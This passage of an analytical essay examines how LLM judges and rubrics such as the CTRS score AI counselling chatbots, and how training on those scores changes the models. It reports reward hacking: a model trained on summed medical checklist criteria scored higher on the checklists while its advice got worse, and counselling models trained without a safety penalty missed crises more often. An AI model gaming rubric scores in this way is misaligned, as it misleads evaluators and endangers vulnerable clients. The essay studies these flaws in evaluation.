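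The actual penalty may have been heavier than the formula implies, because Huang and colleagues elsewhere describe the reward as a weighted average of the marks. If they did average the nine items, each extra mark would add only about 0.02 to the reward, and one flag would cancel out 5.4 marks. Averaging is also consistent with their report that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training. With the untrained model's average marks and flags, a sum would have stayed well above zero. Averaging the marks instead of adding them makes a safety failure count nine times as much relative to each mark, and the CTRS gives no basis for deciding which weight is right.

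### Checking the judge against clinicians

Huang and colleagues tested the judge on 116 conversations, using seven models as counsellors so that the quality would vary. The two CBT practitioners, both coauthors of the paper, rated the conversations without knowing which model had produced which. They had prepared by watching the Beck Institute's training videos together and discussing the anchors. Both practitioners rated the same 23 conversations, and only one of them rated each of the other 93.

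The judge's marks had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners'. Huang and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the CTRS in which human raters had a reliability of 0.59. These are different statistics, so they don't show that the judge is as good as a person, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the scale itself.

The researchers then ran the judge on 133 sessions with human counsellors from AnnoMI, a public collection whose compilers had labelled 110 of them as high quality and 23 as low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the high-quality sessions an average of 0.41 and the low-quality sessions 0.13. Given one session picked at random from each group, the judge would score the high-quality one higher about 93 per cent of the time.

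This was an easy test, however, because most people could pick out the bad sessions. The judge gave them about 1.5 out of 6 for interpersonal effectiveness, which is between hostile and aloof. The good sessions averaged 27 out of 66, well below the pass mark. The sessions in AnnoMI are motivational interviewing, so the counsellors had no reason to set a CBT agenda or homework, but the judge marked them down for not doing so.

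Since the practitioners and the judge worked from the same anchors, even perfect agreement couldn't show that the rubric rewards what helps clients.

### What other designs count

CounselingEval has only six items, three of which cover general counselling skills. Two of those three, understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, make up a third of its marks, compared with two elevenths on the full CTRS. The trainee's chatbot would average 3.3 out of 6, almost the same as its 3.4 on the full scale, but a warm counsellor who never set an agenda or homework would score much higher on the shorter test.

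Lee and colleagues had models counsel 450 simulated clients, built from 150 profiles that each had a positive, a neutral and a negative version. Their own model, CAMEL, scored higher on all six items than models trained on other counselling data. Its best version scored 5.97 out of 6 for interpersonal effectiveness and 4.42 for understanding. But the researchers had used the same six items to select CAMEL's training data, discarding every conversation that averaged below 5. Although GPT-3.5 scored the training conversations and GPT-4o scored the test, CAMEL had still learned from examples chosen to do well on the test's criteria.

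To check GPT-4o's scores, psychologists among the coauthors rated 100 conversations. GPT-4o put the conversations in a similar order for the CBT skills, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but for the general skills the rank correlation was only 0.19. The ordinary correlation for the general skills was higher, at 0.60, which may mean that a few unusual conversations produced most of the agreement. Lee and colleagues conclude that LLM judges could replace experts, partly because GPT-4o came closer to the psychologists than untrained raters did. Their figures support this for the CBT skills, but hardly for the general skills, which make up half of the test and include understanding and warmth.

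Three psychologists who compared conversations directly preferred CAMEL to a rival that seemed to preach at its clients, but they also thought CAMEL asked superficial questions and explored too little of what was particular to each client. Those criticisms are hard to reconcile with its score of 4.42 for understanding, if the score means roughly what it would on the CTRS, where a 4 already requires good listening.

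Some builders have moved away from scoring a single therapy. CARE-Bench, a Chinese-language test by Wang and colleagues, combines twelve items on the working alliance, twelve from Barrett-Lennard's inventory on empathy, and eleven on general counselling skills such as reflecting feelings and challenging inconsistencies. It has no items for CBT agendas or thought records. Its 500 client profiles come from published case reports. Ten psychologists chatted with the simulated clients and wrote rules to make them more lifelike, such as using short, direct language for a child. Before each simulated client's reply goes to the counsellor, a program turns the rules into yes-or-no questions and revises the reply if it breaks a rule.

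The alliance and empathy items in CARE-Bench are statements for a client to agree or disagree with, such as "Counselor reacts to my words but does not see the way I feel". But GPT-4o, not the simulated client, scores them after reading the finished conversation. The scores are therefore an observer's guess at how much empathy the client felt, even though the statements are worded from the client's point of view.

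Wang and colleagues tested six models, and DeepSeek-R1 came first on all three scales. This counts somewhat against the idea that skilled models lack warmth, although a single judge scored every model and could have been biased towards one of them. GPT-4o, which was in effect scoring its own responses, came second for counselling skills but fifth for empathy, a difference that a single total would have hidden. The differences among the models in the middle were small.

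The scores hardly support the paper's further claim that affective empathy is a weakness common to all the models. On a scale from −3 to +3, GPT-4o gave average marks of 1.61 for affective empathy and 1.68 for cognitive empathy. When two psychologists scored a sample of 100 conversations, the averages were 1.63 and 1.64. Wang and colleagues report an average "consistency" of 0.72 between GPT-4o and the psychologists, without naming the statistic. A correlation of 0.72 would be good agreement, but if the figure is the share of matching marks, it could be much less impressive.

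PsychEval, by Pan and colleagues, is the most ambitious of these designs. It covers five schools of therapy and a mixed approach, with six to ten sessions for each client, and uses eighteen instruments. Half rate the counsellor and half rate the client. Some, such as the Working Alliance Inventory, apply to every therapy. Others depend on the school, such as the CTRS for CBT counsellors and the Therapist Empathy Scale for humanistic counsellors.

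Because the scale is matched to the therapy, a person-centred counsellor doesn't lose marks for not setting homework. But some of the pairings are odd. "Postmodern" counsellors, who help clients to retell their life stories or build on what already works, are scored on the scale for motivational interviewing. Pan and colleagues also use the Therapist Empathy Scale only for humanistic therapy, as if detailed attention to empathy were that school's speciality. The shared measures do cover empathy, but more briefly. On the common factors view, every school should be scored on the Therapist Empathy Scale.

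The main results compare collections of conversations rather than counsellor models. Pan and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn 369 published case reports into dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge these against earlier collections. Their dialogues scored 9.19 on the CTRS, while the *CACTUS* conversations scored 1.41. Yet when Lee and colleagues built *CACTUS*, they kept only conversations that averaged at least 5 out of 6 on items from the same scale.

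The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted different things. Pan and colleagues say their version focuses on structured elements, including agenda setting and homework, which the earlier team had dropped. The judges and prompts also differed, and any of these differences could have changed the scores. A CTRS score from one automatic test evidently can't be compared with one from another, even though both tests take their authority from the same clinical scale. For their human check, Pan and colleagues had psychology researchers check a random selection of the generated dialogues for clinical logic and consistency, and correct or regenerate weak passages. This improves the dialogues but doesn't test whether the judge's marks are accurate.

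Other designs change what is scored or the form of the result. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL, rates single utterances on six principles, one of which is warmth. Scoring each utterance shows exactly where a counsellor went wrong, so the "Great" from the trainee's chatbot would be hard to miss among ten turns. But some qualities appear only over several turns, as when Rogers's facilitator found the right word at the third attempt.

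CounselReflect reports a profile of scores instead of one total. The trainee's chatbot would show a 4 for agenda and a 2 for understanding, so a supervisor could see what to work on. Anyone who wants to rank models or train one still has to decide how many marks for agenda make up for a missing mark for understanding. Most builders of these tests weight all items equally, without testing whether clients would agree.

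## Which items decide the total score, and what training on it changes

Two of the eleven items on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, cover empathy and warmth most directly. They carry 18 per cent of the marks, which seems to support the critics' first premise, that the total depends mostly on technique, but an item's share of the marks can differ greatly from its influence on a ranking. An item can affect the order of the chatbots only if their scores on it differ. If every chatbot in a comparison gets 5 for interpersonal effectiveness, the item adds 5 to each total and leaves their order unchanged.

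### How much each item contributes to a lead

One way to measure an item's influence is to work out how much of the spread in the totals comes from it:

share of item i = Cov(xᵢ, T) ÷ Var(T)

Here xᵢ is the mark on item i and T is the total. Var(T) is the variance of the totals across the models, and Cov(xᵢ, T) is the covariance between the item's marks and the totals, which is large when models with high totals also do well on the item. The shares add up to 1 because the total is the sum of the items. With only two models, an item's share is the difference between their marks on that item divided by the difference between their totals. The share is negative if the model with the higher total got the lower mark on that item.

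In the invented case where a mechanical counsellor beats a perceptive one by 49 to 39, he leads by 18 marks on the other nine items and trails by 8 on these two, so these two contribute −80 per cent of his 10-mark lead. Critics worry about this pattern, in which the counsellor with better technique wins despite showing less warmth.

Huang and colleagues published item scores in *TherapyGym* that show whether this happened. They compared several ways of improving the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on the judge's marks. Another was GEPA, a prompt optimisation method that uses the marks to rewrite the model's instructions and leaves the model unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the GRPO version scored 0.611 and the GEPA version 0.470. That is about 40 and 31 marks out of 66, so the GRPO version just reached the usual pass mark of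 40 and the GEPA version fell short.

| Item | Untrained | Prompt optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Share of lead over prompt optimisation | Share of lead over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.000 | 0.142 | 0.417 | 18% | 9% |
| Feedback | 0.139 | 0.375 | 0.650 | 18% | 11% |
| Understanding | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.767 | 5% | 6% |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.606 | 0.808 | 0.783 | −2% | 4% |
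| Collaboration | 0.244 | 0.433 | 0.683 | 16% | 10% |
| Pacing | 0.189 | 0.508 | 0.600 | 6% | 9% |
| Guided discovery | 0.106 | 0.258 | 0.750 | 32% | 14% |
| Focus on key thoughts | 0.244 | 0.592 | 0.700 | 7% | 10% |
| Strategy for change | 0.117 | 0.542 | 0.567 | 2% | 10% |
| CBT techniques | 0.072 | 0.475 | 0.633 | 10% | 13% |
| Homework | 0.017 | 0.342 | 0.167 | −11% | 3% |

Understanding and interpersonal effectiveness together account for about 3 per cent of the lead over prompt optimisation and 10 per cent of the lead over the untrained model. Both improved versions were already good at them, averaging between 4.2 and 4.9 out of 6, so their scores differed little. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in eight general-purpose models, which all did best on these two items and struggled with agenda and homework. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 0.950 for understanding and 0.917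 for interpersonal effectiveness, which left almost no room to score higher on either.

Other comparisons give very different shares. Huang and colleagues also trained a version on counselling transcripts to imitate human therapists' replies, and it did worse than the untrained model, by 0.140 to 0.203. The two items account for 70 per cent of that loss, and the mark for interpersonal effectiveness nearly halved. The researchers don't explain this drop, but perhaps therapists' brief replies seem cold in writing, without the therapist's voice. When the judge scored human counselling sessions that other researchers had labelled as good or bad, the two items accounted for 27 per cent of the difference between the groups, one and a half times their share of the marks.

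Across all five versions of Qwen3-4B (the fifth learned from pairs of better and worse conversations), the two items account for 16 per cent of the spread, close to their 18 per cent share of the marks. Ranking the five versions on these two items alone gives the same order as the total, although the top two are close, at 0.775 and 0.750. So technique decided the margin between the best two versions, but the higher-scoring one was not a colder or less perceptive counsellor. The agreement between the two rankings would be more convincing with separate judges, because one judge gave all eleven marks after reading each conversation, and a good impression on one item may have raised the marks on the others.

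It is also debatable which items count as technique. Collaboration means giving the client an active part in the session, feedback means finding out how the client has taken it, and guided discovery means letting clients reach their own conclusions. A counsellor can hardly do any of these well without paying attention to the client. Counting all three as relational raises the relational share of the lead over prompt optimisation from 3 per cent to 69 per cent. Even the agenda item requires the therapist to agree the agenda with the patient, and agreement on goals is part of the working alliance.

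On the feedback item, a judge can give some credit just for asking "Does that make sense?", so critics could fairly object that a chatbot can ask it routinely without caring about the answer. Adding up the marks differently won't settle this objection, because it concerns whether judges can tell good collaboration from a routine question.

### How far raters agree on each item

It is risky to let an item decide a ranking if raters can't agree on how to score it. On the 23 conversations that both of Huang and colleagues' clinicians scored, agreement was low for warmth and for some technique items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for interpersonal effectiveness and 0.44 for understanding, and it was lowest for guided discovery, at 0.23, and CBT techniques, at 0.35. It was much higher for pacing, at 0.72, and homework, at 0.70. Raters seem to agree best when they can point to something in the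 transcript, such as a task set for the week, and less well when they have to judge the counsellor's skill.

The sample is too small to support much more than that. The 95 per cent interval for interpersonal effectiveness runs from about 0.04 to 0.70 and the one for pacing from about 0.5 to 0.9, so they overlap. The interval for guided discovery includes zero, so the clinicians may have agreed on it no better than chance, yet this item accounts for almost a third of reinforcement learning's lead over prompt optimisation. Without the two items that the clinicians agreed on least, the lead shrinks from 0.141 to 0.100.

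The choice of judge also changes how much warmth can count. Huang and colleagues had three language models score the same thirty conversations by the untrained model and thirty by the trained one. For interpersonal effectiveness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the untrained model 0.56, DeepSeek-R1 gave it 0.78 and o3-mini gave it 0.91. When an untrained model already scores 0.91 for warmth, a better one can gain very little, so the item does little to tell the two apart. On the nine items that all three judges scored, understanding and interpersonal effectiveness accounted for 18 per cent of the trained model's lead under Claude but only 8 per cent under o3-mini.

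The judges also differed in how well their scores tracked the clinicians'. Claude's rank correlation with the clinicians was 0.55 for understanding and 0.30 for agenda, the reverse of what critics would predict. The o3-mini results did fit the critics' view, with a correlation of 0.77 for focus on key thoughts but 0.13 for understanding, which fell to −0.13 when the researchers added examples to the model's instructions. A developer who had chosen o3-mini as the judge could have used it to recognise a focused CBT session, but its marks for understanding would have been close to random.

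### What training on the total changed

During training, too, an item has influence only if its marks differ between conversations. GRPO learns by comparing a model's conversations with the same simulated client, so if they all get the same mark on an item, that mark cancels out and the model learns nothing from it. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion saturated and has a second model rewrite it to demand more. If a counsellor always gets 5 for warmth, the rewritten item might require it to notice when a client has had enough sympathy.

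Qwen3-4B had plenty of room to improve, so saturation was not a serious problem. Two clinicians scored twenty conversations from the model before training and twenty from after, without knowing which version they were reading. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Training covered nine items at once, and the clinicians' marks also rose on the two that are hardest to fake, from 1.6 to 4.0 out of 6 for understanding and from 2.3 to 4.0 for interpersonal effectiveness.

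The clinicians gave the untrained model 0.26 for understanding and 0.38 for interpersonal effectiveness, lower than the judge's 0.43 and 0.58 for the same conversations. The judge seems to have given more credit than the clinicians did for reassurance such as "you're not alone in this". As a result, the judge's scores show less improvement on these two items than the clinicians' scores do.

Other results also suggest that the model learned more than the preferences of one judge. Guided discovery and CBT techniques were not part of the reward, yet the judge's marks for both rose sharply, including with two client simulators not used in training. With one of these, guided discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71. An outside clinician scored ten conversations from each version of the model, giving the trained version 0.689 and the untrained version 0.189. The published spread among the untrained version's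 ten sessions is less than one mark out of 54, which is surprisingly small, so it may be a standard error.

Warmth didn't always improve with the total. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the judge's average score more than tripled, from 0.09 to 0.29, but the mark for interpersonal effectiveness barely changed, going from 0.43 to 0.42. This result comes from only one small model and one judge.

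#### Does CBT vocabulary raise the score?

A model might also raise its score by sounding like a CBT therapist. To test this, Huang and colleagues rewrote two or three of the counsellor's replies in each of 320 sessions to include phrases from CBT and the rating scale, without trying to improve the content. The average number of these phrases per session rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but the score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Lengthening the same replies without adding the phrases gave almost the same score, 0.227.

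This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that jargon alone earns a high score. It doesn't test the version critics care about most, that a counsellor can score well by applying techniques without understanding the client. The counsellor who answered a bereaved woman's regret by naming a thinking error and setting homework was carrying out the techniques, not just using the vocabulary. To test this version, researchers would need to rewrite sessions to remove the understanding but keep the techniques.

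Huang and colleagues publish transcripts to show what training achieved, and one comes close to this kind of counselling. A simulated client is anxious about being intimate again and says that letting their guard down feels like risking everything. The trained model replies that this is "a pattern of catastrophizing—assuming the worst without evidence". It has no basis for saying the client lacks evidence, because in the published version it asks no questions, not even about a past partner. In their notes, the researchers credit this reply with identifying an automatic thought and explaining the reasoning behind CBT. They also count the model's opening offer to break the problem down as setting an agenda, although it never asks what the client wants to discuss.

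Another published transcript is much better. A client says that a project fell apart, and the trained model asks for one moment when the client thought it had to be perfect, then asks what they were afraid would happen if the next attempt failed. The client realizes they feared other people would see them as incapable. We can't tell from two transcripts which kind is more common, but the same training can produce both, and the researchers regarded both as successes.

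#### Higher marks and missed crises

To test whether the safety penalty in the reward mattered, Huang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B without it. The average rate of the four flags was 0.38 for the untrained model, 0.13 for the model trained with the penalty and 0.43 for the one trained without it. The difference was most striking for the flag for failing to address a crisis, which had a rate of 0.1 with the penalty and 0.7 without it.

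The copy trained without the penalty still scored 0.53 for CBT skill, more than three times the untrained model's 0.16. On the CTRS alone it would have looked like a great improvement, although it missed crises at least as often as before. The penalty didn't reduce skill, since the model trained with it scored 0.59. A developer therefore has no reason to leave it out, but needs to know in advance which failures to penalise. The training included no penalty, for example, for making a client feel lectured.

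These safety figures come from the judge, which raises the crisis flag too often. In the 116 conversations used to check it, the clinicians agreed with 21 of its 52 flags, so the true failure rates are probably lower than 0.7 and 0.43. False alarms are less likely to explain the difference between the two trained models, since the same judge scored both. The clinicians also flagged the model trained with the penalty less often, with the rate falling from 0.38 to 0.20, but they didn't rate the model trained without it.

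### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

Medical advice offers a clearer test of how training on summed criteria changes a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to answer health questions with a checklist for each question. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers then scored the trained model on "coverage", using checklists like those in training. They also scored it on "appropriateness", using criteria that practising doctors had written and that the model had never trained on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

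After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so coverage alone would have suggested that the model had improved. Two other judges compared pairs of answers without a checklist and preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 per cent of cases. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

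This happens because each criterion is worth a fixed number of points. A reminder to drink water and a correct decision about going to hospital earn the same reward if they have the same weight, but the reminder is far easier to produce. The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they rephrased the answer.

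They also tested several other explanations. Answers 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate (27.1), so length wasn't the main cause. Changing the weights didn't help (25.3), but changing how the same criteria were combined brought appropriateness back up to about 35 to 37.

A counselling chatbot could similarly miss a client's hint about suicide and recover the lost marks with an agenda, a summary and some homework. *TherapyGym* without its safety penalty seems to have worked somewhat like this. But CTRS marks depend partly on skill, so just naming a technique shouldn't earn much, and Huang and colleagues' vocabulary test suggests that it doesn't. Their counsellor also had to respond to a client over five turns, while the medical model could put everything it knew into one answer.

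The effect also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. In dialogue, the judges who saw no checklist preferred the trained model. Counselling involves both clinical decisions and conversation, so these results don't settle whether the training would make counselling responses better or worse.

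In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,400 Chinese counselling cases, using rubrics that a language model had written for each case. They then tested the models on new cases with similar rubrics and on HeartBench, a separate set of 296 counselling dialogues with its own criteria. Across four methods of training on rubrics, scores on the new cases rose by 43 to 53 points. On HeartBench, eleven of the twelve trained models improved, but by at most 6.4 points. The twelfth fell from 45.6 to 34.0, although its score on the new cases rose from 30 to 75.

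The two tests use different scales, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the models seem to have learned mostly how to satisfy one style of rubric. The training usually helped a little with other counselling criteria and did serious harm only once. But HeartBench is also a rubric scored by a language model, so it can't show whether a client would have preferred any of the trained models.

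### Criteria that must hold together

As a remedy, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria for a question into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For medical questions the groups follow the steps of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

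Giving credit only when all the criteria in a group are met changes which improvements are most worth learning. Suppose a model meets two of a group's three criteria 90 per cent of the time and the third only 20 per cent. If these events are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16 per cent. Perfecting one of the easy criteria raises that to 18 per cent. Improving the hard one from 20 to 30 per cent brings it to 24 per cent, a gain more than four times as large. If the criteria were added with equal weights, the two improvements would raise the score by the same amount.

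With the new groups, appropriateness reached 36.8 instead of 26.0, and coverage also rose, to 35.0. The gain in appropriateness was little more than a third of what the model had lost in training. The group scores are still added together, so a model can fail one group and make up the credit in another. Appropriateness was about the same, at 36.7, when the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single overall score. Training the model to imitate sample answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 and was the only method to beat the untrained model's 54.1.

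Nobody in these studies tried joint criteria on the CTRS, but their effect on the scores of the mechanical and perceptive counsellors is easy to work out. The mechanical counsellor had 2s for understanding and interpersonal effectiveness and 5s for everything else, while the perceptive one had 6s for those two items and 3s for the rest. In this example, the relational group contains feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration. The other seven items form two groups, one for the session's structure and one for techniques of change, and each of the three groups is worth as many points as it has items. CTRS items are marked on a scale, so a developer must also choose which mark counts as meeting an item.

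If that mark is 3, the perceptive counsellor earns all 11 points, because she gets at least 3 on everything. The mechanical counsellor earns 7, because his two 2s lose him the whole relational group. If the required mark is 4, he still earns 7, but she earns nothing, because every group contains at least one of her 3s. Joint criteria can therefore stop technique from compensating for poor understanding, or they can penalise a perceptive counsellor for mediocre technique more harshly than the total does. The outcome depends on the required mark the developer sets, and the scale was never meant to work this way.

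A simpler design would require a minimum mark only for the few things whose absence makes a session bad, and add up everything else as before. Responding to a crisis is an obvious candidate, and understanding is a reasonable one if the developer has a judge that can score it accurately. A judge like o3-mini, whose marks for understanding had almost no relation to the clinicians', would fail counsellors almost at random.

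### Rewarding progress through a session

Developers can also reward an AI counsellor for completing the steps of a therapy rather than for its scores on a scale. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) divides a first CBT session into eleven stages, from greeting the client to asking for feedback. At each turn, a small program trained by reinforcement learning chooses one of seven intentions, such as "support", "clarify" or "identify maladaptive cognitions", and a language model writes a matching reply. The session moves on when the client's answer seems to meet the stage's goal, or when a turn limit is reached.

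The reward for each turn is:

R = ½ × relevance + ½ × self-disclosure − 0.001 × turns spent in the stage

Relevance has two parts, the likelihood that the counsellor's reply follows from what the client said and the likelihood that it meets the stage's goal. Another language model estimates both by checking whether one text implies the other. Self-disclosure counts the client's first-person pronouns and mentions of personal matters such as family or work.

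Half the reward therefore depends on the client, which seems promising, but the measures are crude. A client who says "I told you, I don't want to talk about my family" would count as opening up, because the sentence has three first-person pronouns and mentions a personal matter. The test of whether a counsellor's reply follows from the client's words favours merely repeating them over asking a perceptive question, which doesn't follow from them in this sense at all. Some of the stage goals also favour compliance. The summary stage is complete when the client agrees with every point, and the homework stage when the client accepts all of it, though a real client might do both just to end the conversation.

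The training worked by its own standards. With simulated anxious clients, the trained program met the stage goals better than one that chose intentions at random (0.85 against 0.77) and needed fewer replies. Clients also wrote and disclosed more than they did with any of the simpler chatbots tested.

The results for distress were less consistent. Zhang and colleagues used an emotion classifier to estimate how far each client's distress fell from the start of the session to its lowest point. *DeepSAGE* did best with anxious clients, scoring 0.93. With depressed clients, a language model asked only to be a supportive counsellor did best, scoring 0.93 against *DeepSAGE*'s 0.79. A model given instructions for each CBT stage scored only 0.38.

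None of the differences in distress among depressed clients was statistically significant, so they don't show that structure gets in the way when people are depressed. The measure uses a client's lowest distress during the conversation rather than their distress at the end, so a client who cheered up for one reply and then felt worse would count as improved. The clients were language models, so the classifier measured distress in generated text rather than in people.

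Six mental-health experts reviewed eighteen of *DeepSAGE*'s conversations. They rated two thirds as resembling real counselling, and some praised the way it reused clients' own language. But they noticed generic phrases of validation, too many questions, and moves towards solutions before the counsellor had sufficiently reflected what the client felt. These faults are close to what critics of AI rubrics predict, and the experts found them after reading whole conversations. The reward would not have discouraged the early solutions, because a solution that suits the current stage earns points for relevance whether or not the client is ready for it.

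The clearest failure came in a safety test, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the trained program messages from clients at serious risk. One client said that a partner had shoved them the night before and that they were scared to go home. The program chose "identify maladaptive cognitions" for every message, so it treated this client's reasonable fear of violence as a thought to examine. The researchers point out that the program had no option for referring a client to emergency help, and they describe its choice as the closest action available, although "support" was one of the other six options. They say the system shouldn't be used with real people in its current form.

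## How well judges recognise empathy in a transcript

The objection's second premise is that judges recognise technique and stock phrases more readily than real understanding. Poor agreement between raters on empathy alone wouldn't prove this, because judges can make many mistakes without consistently favouring either.

### Noise, leniency and bias

If a judge's marks for understanding are too high as often as they are too low, whoever the counsellor is, the errors are noise. They make any single mark unreliable but mostly cancel out over many conversations. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, an average over 100 conversations will typically be wrong by only about 0.15 marks.

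A lenient judge who scores every counsellor one mark too high affects who passes but not how they rank. Bias towards one kind of counsellor can change the ranking, but it supports the objection that rubrics reward knowledge over warmth only if it favours mechanical counsellors.

Some bias of this kind is easy to overlook because the judge still ranks the counsellors correctly. The invented mechanical counsellor beats the perceptive one by 10 marks overall, despite getting 2 to her 6 on both understanding and interpersonal effectiveness. A judge who uses a narrower range of marks on these two items might give him two 4s and her two 5s. She would still rank higher on both, but the mechanical counsellor's overall lead would grow to 16 marks. Compressing the marks for a quality therefore penalises whoever is best at it, even if the judge doesn't favour technique.

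Any of these faults could cause a low agreement statistic. To find bias, researchers have to compare different counsellors' average marks.

### What raters agree about

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that LLM judges can match experts. They collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three LLMs answered 21 questions about them, drawn from four frameworks. The LLMs were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), and the main results use Gemini.

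The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. This slightly favours Gemini, because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' marks, which is steadier than any one expert's. Still, Gemini was clearly close to expert level, and it tended to have trouble with the same questions as the experts.

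As critics would expect, the experts agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76), but much less on whether a reply communicated understanding (0.29) or used paraphrasing to show it (0.43). Human experts have this difficulty too, so machines are not the cause, and the low agreement is evidence of noise in the ratings rather than bias.

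The experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make the other person feel understood. But their answers to this question were closely correlated with their answers to eight others. For eight of the nine questions, answers to the rest predicted about 90 per cent or more of the variation. The experts may therefore have agreed about which replies were good overall, rather than about which would make the person feel understood.

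*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to simulated users in distress, some of whom also have delusions, and reused four empathy questions from one of these frameworks. Five trained annotators, three of them graduate students in computer science, scored 180 replies, and the researchers compared their scores with those of an AI judge, the 2025 model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Agreement between the judge and the annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 to 0.82 on three measures of safety, such as whether the chatbot directed the user to help, but only 0.31 to 0.55 on the four empathy questions.

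The annotators had just as much trouble agreeing with each other about empathy (0.27 to 0.49). They agreed with the judge more than with each other on whether a reply validated the user's emotions. Even on questions about observable behaviour, they reached only 0.49 for unsolicited advice and 0.39 for encouraging the user to say more, while Kumar and colleagues' experts had reached 0.69 on both. The two studies used different agreement statistics, but how easy a behaviour is to recognise evidently depends on who scores it and how much of the conversation they score at once.

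#### When the counsellors hardly differ

A larger study, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. The researchers built the MentalAlign-70k dataset from 1,000 messages about mental health, each with one human reply and nine from chatbots. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies on seven qualities. The study groups guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety as "cognitive support", and empathy, helpfulness and understanding as "affective resonance". The AI judges were GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini (all 2025), and the researchers excluded any scores a judge gave to models from its own family.

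They averaged each chatbot's marks over all the conversations and then calculated two intraclass correlations:

consistency = (R − E) ÷ (R + (k − 1)E)

absolute agreement = (R − E) ÷ (R + (k − 1)E + k(J − E)/n)

R measures how much the n chatbots' average marks differ, J measures how much the k raters differ in overall generosity, and E measures the remaining variation. A judge who adds the same amount to every mark raises J, which lowers absolute agreement but leaves consistency unchanged. If the chatbots hardly differ, R is small and both absolute agreement and consistency will be low, even when the judge's errors are small.

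Consistency was high for guidance (0.85 to 0.95) and nearly as high for empathy (0.84 to 0.91). The empathy figures are less certain. With only nine chatbots to rank, the 95 per cent interval for Claude runs from 0.43 to 0.96. The figures also measure how well the judges rank chatbots after 1,000 conversations, when most of the noise has cancelled out, so they are weak evidence of how well a judge reads any one reply.

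For safety, consistency was only 0.26 to 0.69, probably mainly because the chatbots were rated so similarly rather than because of the judges. The experts' average safety marks for the nine chatbots all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5. A companion study, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that experts' marks varied half as much for safety as for empathy. By contrast, Aquilina and colleagues tested models that often failed badly, so raters had obvious differences to agree about. Guidance's small advantage over empathy may also be partly due to the chatbots differing more in guidance.

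Absolute agreement on empathy was poor, at 0.29 to 0.50, because the judges were too generous. They scored it 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did, on average the largest excess for any of the seven qualities. This rubric defines "empathy" as warmth, validation and concern, so the judges most overrated the warmth expressed in the text. They overrated "understanding", which means how accurately the reply reflects the user's experience, by only 0.03 to 0.40 points.

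#### Judges that miss technique as well

If judges find technique easy to recognise, they should score adherence well. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play both counsellor and client in motivational interviewing sessions. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology and two model judges, GPT-5-Nano (2025) and GLM-5 (2026), scored 120 of these dialogues. The experts agreed well on adherence, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.51 across all six qualities in the rubric.

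The judges' empathy marks barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 for GPT-5-Nano and 0.03 for GLM-5). The correlations for adherence were hardly better (0.11 and 0.17), and with 120 dialogues neither is reliably different from zero. The judges agreed most with the experts on whether the session made progress (0.43 and 0.54). So the judges mostly couldn't recognise the technique that experts saw in these transcripts, which counts against the premise that the rubrics reward knowledge over warmth.

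Meng and colleagues report that the judges gave uniformly high marks for adherence, while the experts' marks varied more. On empathy, the experts' marks also varied little, averaging 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5 for the dialogues of two counsellor models. When nearly every dialogue gets full marks, no judge's marks can correlate highly with the experts', so these dialogues are a poor test of whether judges recognise empathy.

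### Compressed marks

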